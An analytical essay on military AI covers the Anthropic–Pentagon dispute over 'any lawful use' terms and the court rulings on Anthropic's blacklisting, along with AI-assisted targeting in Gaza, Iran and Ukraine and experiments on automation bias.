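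In two American surveys, Horowitz and Maxey (2026, *Morally opposed?*) found that moral conviction about autonomous weapons was common, while some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. A campaign that mainly warns about errors could therefore lose much of its support if an army produced credible evidence that its machines made fewer mistakes than its pilots. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka suggest combining that warning with the argument that machines should not kill people. This argument doesn't depend on the machines' accuracy, but it seems to persuade fewer people.

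## Company pledges and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Technology companies have also promised to limit what their products may do in war. For years, few of these promises cost them much business. That changed in 2026, when the Pentagon told its AI suppliers to drop their own limits on military use. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, refused to drop two of its limits.

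### Earlier pledges

Google made the best-known promise after its employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google had begun the work in 2017. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter of protest, and some resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract and published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people.

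In one way this pledge went further than requiring human agency, because it ruled out weapons even if a person chose every target. But it still allowed Google to do plenty of military business, such as storing an army's data, because injury isn't the principal purpose of that work. In 2022 Google became one of four companies sharing a large Pentagon contract for cloud computing.

In February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI uses it had ruled out. Two of its executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. The new principles promise "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. Google had replaced a flat refusal with a qualified promise much like the OECD's, and nobody outside the company could stop it.

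In an open letter in October 2022, six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and China's Unitree, made a narrower promise not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves. The pledge rules out putting a rifle on a walking robot even if a soldier fires every shot by remote control, but it does not cover autonomous missiles made by other companies. In May 2024 Chinese troops exercising in Cambodia displayed a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked like one of Unitree's. Unitree said it did not sell to the army, which may well be true, since anyone can buy such a robot and attach a gun to it.

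OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it replaced the ban with a rule against using its services to harm people or to develop or use weapons. By the end of that year it was working with the arms company Anduril on defences against drones.

Anthropic had also loosened its terms. By January 2026, its policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

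Each of these companies wrote its own policy and could change it on its own. A contract is harder to change because the customer has to agree, so the terms a company insists on in a contract are better evidence of what it regards as a duty.

### The "any lawful use" memo

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon did not treat these terms as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

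That autumn the two sides began discussing a wider deployment, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made this negotiating position general policy. An AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The department had to use models without usage policies "that may limit lawful military applications". It also had to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't reliably do what people want.

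Under this wording, a supplier can't add limits beyond existing law. Existing law doesn't forbid the munition in the earlier example, so a supplier that accepted the clause would have no contractual grounds to object if its model selected the munition's targets in a lawful attack.

### Why Anthropic refused

On weapons, Anthropic's main objection was that the technology wasn't ready. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake might be. In a January email, he said the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and were not an attempt to second-guess the military's expertise. In a public statement in February, he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to help with research on making them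 more reliable.

Anthropic's main reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons is that it isn't reliable enough. This puts the company closer to Ronald Arkin, who supports a temporary moratorium, than to the people who signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. If a future version of Claude could tell tanks from lorries more accurately than trained officers, even under mud and tarpaulins, Anthropic's main objection would no longer apply, but the pledge's signatories would still refuse to work on such a weapon.

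Anthropic would still have some concerns if autonomous weapons became more accurate. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" on both surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A government that wanted to crush its own citizens would be more dangerous with accurate, obedient machines than with unreliable ones. But this concern is about who controls the weapons, and having a person approve each strike would not resolve it if that person worked for the same government.

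Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance is more clearly one of principle. The company told the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". For example, American agencies can buy records of where people's phones have been. A team of analysts might use them to follow a few dozen people, whereas software could follow millions and work out who attends which church or political meeting. Anthropic also raised the practical concern that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, but says only that AI is "not yet reliable enough" for autonomous weapons.

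Anthropic has suffered more than any other company for insisting on human control over weapons, yet even it does not claim that a human must always decide. This makes the dispute weaker evidence of an international consensus that a human must always decide.

### The ultimatum and the blacklisting

Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. According to an undisputed account by Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Alternatively, Hegseth might treat the company as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply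 Claude without restrictions.

On 26 February Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said that the department did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was accurate, Anthropic's two limits would not have stopped anything the department planned to do, and the two sides disagreed about who could set limits.

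The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do business with the company. Formal determinations under two statutes followed on 3 March. This was the first week of a war with Iran, in which American forces were reportedly still using Claude. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, sent Amodei contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

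Michael had argued for the designation two days earlier in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also complained that the company wanted terms stricter than the law, had become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and had questioned the use of its technology in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked this last complaint to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

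Michael's most worrying claim was that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under fire can hardly wait for a company's permission. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

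### How two courts reached opposite results

Anthropic had to sue in two places because Hegseth had used two statutes. It sued over section 3252, an older defence-procurement law, before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. The other statute was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review exclusions under it.

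| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| The effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system's use | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" its use |
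| Result | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by 2 to 1 on 25 September 2026 |

A company might sell the army navigation software and say openly that the software will not plot routes through nature reserves. It would be very hard to call this company an adversary subverting the army's systems. But it is a person who controls how the software works, and the army can't use the software to cross a reserve. If "manipulate" simply means to control and "deny" means to refuse, the company fits the 2018 definition.

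The D.C. Circuit's majority read the words roughly this way. It had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the trade association CCIA, explains that she thought the neighbouring words, such as "sabotage", limited the act to deliberately subversive and deceptive conduct. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so the two rulings can both be right about the definition of a supply-chain risk.

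The wording of the statutes doesn't explain all of the courts' disagreement. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids. The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulating AI. Lin had more evidence of retaliation because she was also judging the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which were much broader and came with angry public statements. But both courts assessed Michael's reasons and drew different conclusions about the motive.

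Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about the technical risk. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other companies' models. The D.C. Circuit said that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't rely on models "trapped in amber". Hegseth's January strategy called for the latest models within 30 days of their public release, so a limit that was absent from one version could arrive in the next. The Pentagon tests each version before using it, and Lin noted that the government had not explained in its record why those tests would miss a problem.

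Lin first blocked the measures in March with a preliminary injunction. Lin's *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* (2026) said everyone agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find a supplier that would allow all lawful uses. It treated whether Claude was safe enough for autonomous weapons as a question of public policy, not one for the court. The D.C. Circuit likewise left it to the secretary to balance the risks. Neither court ruled on whether a person must make the decision to kill.

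After Lin's August ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports. The D.C. Circuit then left the designation under the 2018 act in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending on 20 November.

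### Three contracts compared

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. It published extracts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added stronger wording on surveillance three days after the deal. Google made a deal for classified work later that spring. Its terms are less certain because they come from press reports such as Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, which relied partly on an unnamed source and on reporting by The Information.

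| | What Anthropic sought | What OpenAI published | What Axios reported about Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | "all lawful purposes" | "all lawful use" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control" | A company commitment against their use without "appropriate human oversight" |
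| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | A company commitment against mass surveillance |
| Other high-stakes decisions | No separate exception | No taking over decisions that need a person's approval under the same rules | Not reported |
| Control of safeguards | Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google adjusts its safety settings at the government's request |

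OpenAI's contract is looser than the company's summary of it. The company lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among its red lines, but the contract prohibits this only where another rule requires human control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each target, so a government lawyer could argue that no policy "requires human control" for a weapon such as our munition, and that the prohibition therefore doesn't apply to it.

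The clause on other high-stakes decisions likewise applies only where a rule already requires a person's approval. For example, if a regulation says that an official must approve an employee's dismissal, OpenAI's model may not make that decision in the official's place.

The wording on surveillance is stronger. The Pentagon agreed not to track or monitor Americans deliberately, even with data it had bought. Since buying such data is often legal, this seems to go beyond existing law, although the clause also includes the phrase "consistent with applicable laws". The clause applies only to intentional use, so it does not clearly cover the accident that worried Anthropic, in which a model gathers more than its user asked for.

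OpenAI says its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. This is plausible for technical safeguards. Anthropic's limits for the Pentagon were only contractual, and the company could not directly see what the military did with Claude. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own software to detect misuse, and has security-cleared engineers and safety researchers involved. OpenAI is therefore better able to notice if the Pentagon breaks its promise, although that promise is weaker than the one Anthropic asked for.

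Running models only in the cloud keeps them out of some weapons. A munition that loses its radio link cannot use a model in a data centre, so OpenAI argues that its deployment could not power fully autonomous weapons. The argument is less convincing for weapons that stay connected. Over a reliable link, a model in a data centre could analyse pictures from fifty drones and send each one a target.

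According to Axios, Google's contract is more permissive than OpenAI's. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the contract, saying that Google "can't veto usage" and relies on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". If Turner is right, Google's commitments in the table do not legally bind the Pentagon.

### If the Pentagon loosened its policy

These differences would matter more if the Pentagon changed its rules. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump told the defence secretary to update the directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and to review it every year. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a rapid update if it sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise human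 judgment.

Suppose a future directive dropped the requirement for human judgment, and the Pentagon wanted a model in a data centre to choose targets for the fifty connected drones. Suppose also that Congress had passed no law against this.

Anthropic's terms would still prohibit the drones, because its exception for lethal autonomous warfare did not depend on Pentagon policy. The two sides might argue over whether a particular system counted as autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon could not settle the argument by rewriting its directive. Google's reported terms would permit the drones, since the use would be lawful, and Google might have to relax the model's safety settings if the government asked.

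OpenAI answers this objection by saying that its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to keep to the current standards even if it later changed them. The published text only partly supports this. One sentence requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems and cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023. That date is a good reason to think the testing requirement would survive a new directive. The sentence on human control has no date and refers to cases where policy "requires" such control, which could mean the policy on the day of signing or on the day of the attack. OpenAI has published only what it calls the relevant language, so another clause may settle the point.

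Even on OpenAI's reading, the contract would preserve a policy that already allows autonomous weapons. The weapons would need realistic testing, and commanders would need to be able to exercise appropriate judgment over them, but nobody would have to approve each target. OpenAI would have to rely on its technical safeguards to enforce the stricter red line it has announced publicly.

Those safeguards may not be secure either. The same June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they can grant waivers for up to a year. It is hard to see how OpenAI could comply while keeping full discretion over its safeguards. The D.C.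 Circuit's reading of the 2018 act adds to the pressure, because under it a company that can make its model refuse a lawful military task is able to "deny" a function.

### Google's claim of a consensus

After its deal became public, Google told Axios that it remained committed to "the private and public sector consensus" against using AI for "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight".

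There is some agreement of this kind. OpenAI says several other leading AI companies generally share its red lines, Anthropic fought for two of them, and the Pentagon said it had no interest in crossing them. But almost everyone could agree to Google's sentence because it uses the word "appropriate". The Pentagon can accept it without changing anything, since its own directive relies on the same word. The sentence's final phrase may also apply to surveillance. If it does, a company could accept mass surveillance of Americans as long as an official supervised it.

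Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed making the phrase more specific by having Congress pass a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, because a person with less time than that may become a rubber stamp. Five seconds is still very little time to decide whether a vehicle belongs to an enemy or a farmer. But an investigator could at least check whether the person had that long, while there is no such test for "appropriate".

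Anduril, a well-known supplier to the Pentagon, sells autonomous weapons. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, argues that there is nothing morally superior about a landmine that can't tell a school bus from a tank. He rejects the idea that autonomy in weapons is wrong in itself, and his argument is similar to Arkin's.

The consensus looks weakest on the last of the four tests. The Pentagon offered large contracts to companies that accepted all lawful uses, and it blacklisted Anthropic, which refused. OpenAI obtained some limits, and Google accepted terms that reportedly contain fewer, 14 months after dropping its promise not to build weapons. Anthropic kept its two limits and says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Google's statement is therefore evidence only that these organisations accept the same phrase.

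### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's main argument for "any lawful use" is that the president and Congress should set the limits on war because they are elected and answer for those limits, unlike the head of a technology company. This argument doesn't depend on wanting machines to make the decisions. Trump and Hegseth made it with a good deal of abuse, while Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, made it more calmly. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a "mission-critical AI vendor" keeping control over lawful military uses.

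Letting suppliers restrict how armed forces use their products carries a real danger, even for people who disagree with the government. In 2022 a businessman, Elon Musk, made a decision for a country at war when he declined Ukraine's request to switch on the Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. If an army used models from five suppliers, each with its own list of forbidden uses, a tool could work for one part of an operation and not for the next. The D.C. Circuit's majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing an important operation to fail.

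Anthropic replies that it never claimed the right to run military operations. Amodei said in a February statement that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had not objected to particular operations. The company had told the Pentagon in advance what it would not sell Claude for, and had offered to help it move to another supplier. On this view, Anthropic resembles a drug company that refuses to supply a prison with drugs for executions. The government can still carry out its policy, but it has to find another supplier.

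The comparison works less well if there are few suppliers and the army has already built its systems around one of them, because a refusal may then delay a policy for months. That risk is a good reason to buy from several companies, as the June memorandum tells agencies to do, and to agree on limits before deployment. It doesn't explain why the government needed to bar contractors from using Anthropic's products for work unrelated to the military.

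Many people at competing companies took Anthropic's side. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting the company in the D.C. Circuit. beSpacific's *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War, Peter B. Hegseth* notes that Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior researchers, was among those who asked to take part in the California case. Their main argument in that case was that developers' restrictions on their own systems are an important safeguard until Congress legislates. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, and asked the Pentagon to offer all AI companies the terms OpenAI had accepted.

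These employees don't necessarily want companies to set the rules permanently. The Pentagon's argument is strongest when elected lawmakers have debated and settled a limit. In this dispute, however, Congress had not yet considered most of what counted as "lawful", and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive that also helped define the term. Axios reported in the spring that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI, and the Senate committee's June draft would still leave much of the question to the Pentagon.

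Judge Henderson also argued in her dissent that if a company can be labeled a security threat for openly enforcing a restriction the government dislikes, whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Companies might then remove limits before anyone asks, and Congress and the public would hear less from the engineers who know how the models fail.

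## Whether people really decide: AI-assisted targeting in war

American forces were reportedly using Claude to assist with targeting in Iran while the Pentagon and Anthropic argued about unsupervised weapons. Israel had already used software in a similar way in Gaza. Neither practice conflicts with the text of the declarations on military AI, because a person formally approves each attack. How meaningful that approval is depends on what the person knew and whether they could realistically refuse.

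### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 +972, a magazine run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, published *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an article about an Israeli system of that name, based on six unnamed intelligence sources. It reported that the software had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that early in the war officers could adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence. One source, quoted by Longreads (2024), said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that they personally spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man.

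That check could catch a woman listed by mistake, since the armed groups' fighters were men, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had been using a militant's old phone. Abraham's sources said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. If the same rate held for all 37,000 names on the list, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake, and a reviewer who checked only their sex would have approved every man among them. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

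Commanders had chosen to review targets this quickly. Fortune (2024) reports that before the war, the army allowed such assassinations only after a thorough assessment found the target to be a senior Hamas operative. After the attack of 7 October 2023, it reportedly lowered that standard, which produced far more targets than officers could assess that thoroughly.

The Israeli military denied much of this. It told reporters that it does not use AI that "identifies terrorist operatives", according to The Washington Times (2024), and it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, according to The Conversation. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it added that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definitions. But this requirement doesn't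 show how long the examinations took in October 2023.

Some outside researchers also doubt that reviews took only 20 seconds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, consider such reports "likely incorrect" and think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders would accept. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to them. Even if Kahn and colleagues are right, a commander who accepts that one name in ten may be wrong has made a more important decision than the officer who approves any single name. American policy allows this kind of human judgment, but that doesn't protect the 3,700 people who may have been wrongly listed.

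More review time would not have solved every problem. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four Israeli digital tools, including Lavender, and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. One used mobile-phone locations to estimate how many people had left an area. A family whose phones had run out of power could appear to have left, and an officer would not discover the error by studying the same screen for longer.

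### A thousand targets in a day

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, the programme that Google left after its employees protested. The system combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help officers find and rank targets. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

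The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) says Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that an Anthropic chatbot helped identify nearly 1,000 targets. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude works with Maven and other software to pick out points of interest but does not directly create targets.

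A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Despite the apparent similarity to Lavender, that speed alone doesn't show that the review was empty, because armies review many targets at once. If 20 teams worked in parallel, each would have about 29 minutes per target. With 100 teams, each would have nearly two and a half hours. Planners had probably also prepared many of the targets long before the war. To judge the review, we would need to know how many people checked the targets and what evidence they had.

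The staffing figures are a better reason for concern. Working around the clock for a day, 2,000 people could spend 48 hours of staff time on each of 1,000 targets, while 20 people could spend about 29 minutes, with no sleep and nobody to check their work. The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed the targets in Iran, so we can't tell which case is closer to what happened.

### The school in Minab

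At about 10:45 that first morning, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that at least 175 people had died, while a UN mission later put the number at 157. At least 123 of the dead were children.

Two officials told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) that a preliminary American military inquiry had found that the United States carried out the attack. President Trump still said in June, "I don’t think it was us," according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

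Bloomberg published the most detailed account of the strike's causes in September, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the administration, summarises that account, but its headline overstates the findings. The investigators listed over-reliance on AI as one contributing cause, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. Bloomberg did report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

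CNN's sources put more of the blame on senior officers. They said officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", even though the Pentagon's own targeting platform displayed alerts about it (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). The New York Times noted that American military intelligence had long focused less on Iran's navy, a priority for Trump in this war, than on its missiles. The Public's Radio adds that Hegseth had drastically cut back the Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians.

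If both accounts are right, people trusted the software's target recommendations but ignored its warnings that the information was old. They would have had a strong motive to do both, because each made attacks faster.

The quality of the evidence probably mattered more than the time available to review it. An officer with 29 minutes and an old photograph of a military compound would have little reason to reject the target, but might reject it within a minute if a photograph from last week showed a playground there.

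Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. This could be true in a narrow sense, since software that works as intended will still produce outdated results from old data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web. David Petraeus, a retired American general, also believes that a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but every cause the investigators listed could have contributed to the strike even if a human made that decision.

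Much is still unknown, including who approved the target, what they saw, how long they had, and whether Claude processed any information about the school. According to a CNN report in Egypt Independent, the investigating general submitted a first version of the report in April, but Central Command, which ran the war, held on to it. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that military leaders also held off on a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike. By 26 November the Pentagon had still not released its findings. The UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

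A person probably made the decision to strike in Minab, but nobody has publicly taken responsibility for it. The United States accepted in 2019 that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, yet nine months after the strike it had not told the families who was responsible.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software is good at detecting that a photograph is years old, but if CNN's sources are right, the platform had already raised alerts. More alerts will help only if nobody can approve a target until someone has dealt with them. The same month, the UN expert group cut from its text a requirement that people review targets identified by AI, which would have been a modest step in that direction.

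### Drones that lose their pilot in Ukraine

In Ukraine, a person usually chooses the target but may be unable to call off the attack. Both armies jam radio signals, so a pilot often loses contact with an attack drone just before it hits. Drone makers have responded with software that guides the drone through the last part of its flight. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone follows its image until impact, even if the link is lost. At 100 km/h, a drone takes 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. If the pilot realises in that time that the vehicle is carrying wounded soldiers, it may be too late to stop the drone.

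Such a drone is still only semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. But in 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out attacks on a small scale without an operator.

For several years these systems were a small part of the war. Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, less than 1% of the total. The next year Auterion won a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits, still few compared with the millions of drones Ukraine was making each year. Kahn and colleagues cite *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a 2025 assessment by Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. The numbers have probably grown since, but neither army publishes how many of its strikes end without a link to an operator.

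Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, a brigade that kept a pilot in contact with each drone until impact would need about five times as many drones to get the same number of hits. Few commanders who are short of drones would accept that just to be able to call off an attack in its last seconds.

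The pilot also cannot choose well without good information. A Ukrainian drone developer said in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) that the attack on Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

### What experiments show about following a machine

Armies rarely let outsiders watch their targeting officers, so the best evidence on how people review a machine's output comes from experiments. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones. After some practice, each person made ten attempts to identify a partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most attempts, an AI system or a human analyst offered advice that was randomly right or wrong, and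 the person could change their answer.

People who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the most. People apparently trust AI more once they know a little about it, but become more careful when they know a lot. Changing an answer is sometimes right, so these figures measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

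Kahn and colleagues separated the two when they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2%.

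This result is fairly encouraging for armies, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52% for the civilians, who would have scored 50% by guessing. The researchers adjusted for this gap too, but they say they can't prove that military training made the difference. The cadets were also students earning a little course credit, not officers working through a list of targets under pressure from a commander.

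Doctors have much more at stake in their own field, and some do worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
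|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the advice was good, so a hospital that tested them only on good advice would have missed the difference between them. Experience helped a lot when the advice was bad, but even the experts got most of those cases wrong. A real product would probably make fewer mistakes than this simulated one, but Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

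Suppose a team reviews 50 targets a day. If the software is wrong about 10% of them, the team sees five mistakes a day and stays suspicious. If the error rate falls to one in a thousand, the team sees a mistake every 20 days. The better software would lead to far fewer wrongful deaths, but the team would be less likely to catch the remaining mistakes. An army could then truthfully say that a person approved every target, even though the reviews had almost no effect on the results.

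### When people make the decision worse

People can also fail by rejecting good advice. The West Point cadets did this in 44.4% of trials and the civilians in 45.1%, far more often than either group followed bad advice. Some participants may have been confident in their first answer rather than distrustful of AI, and the experiment could not distinguish the two. In war, rejecting good advice can be as deadly as following bad advice. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

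Civil governments have relied on human review for longer. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies, including the GDPR, and argued that the evidence did not support them. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, some direct officials to use their own discretion, and some require "meaningful" review. Green found that people usually can't do what any of these policies require.

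American judges often override algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, so more people stay in jail than if the judges had followed the advice. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. London police officers, by contrast, trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

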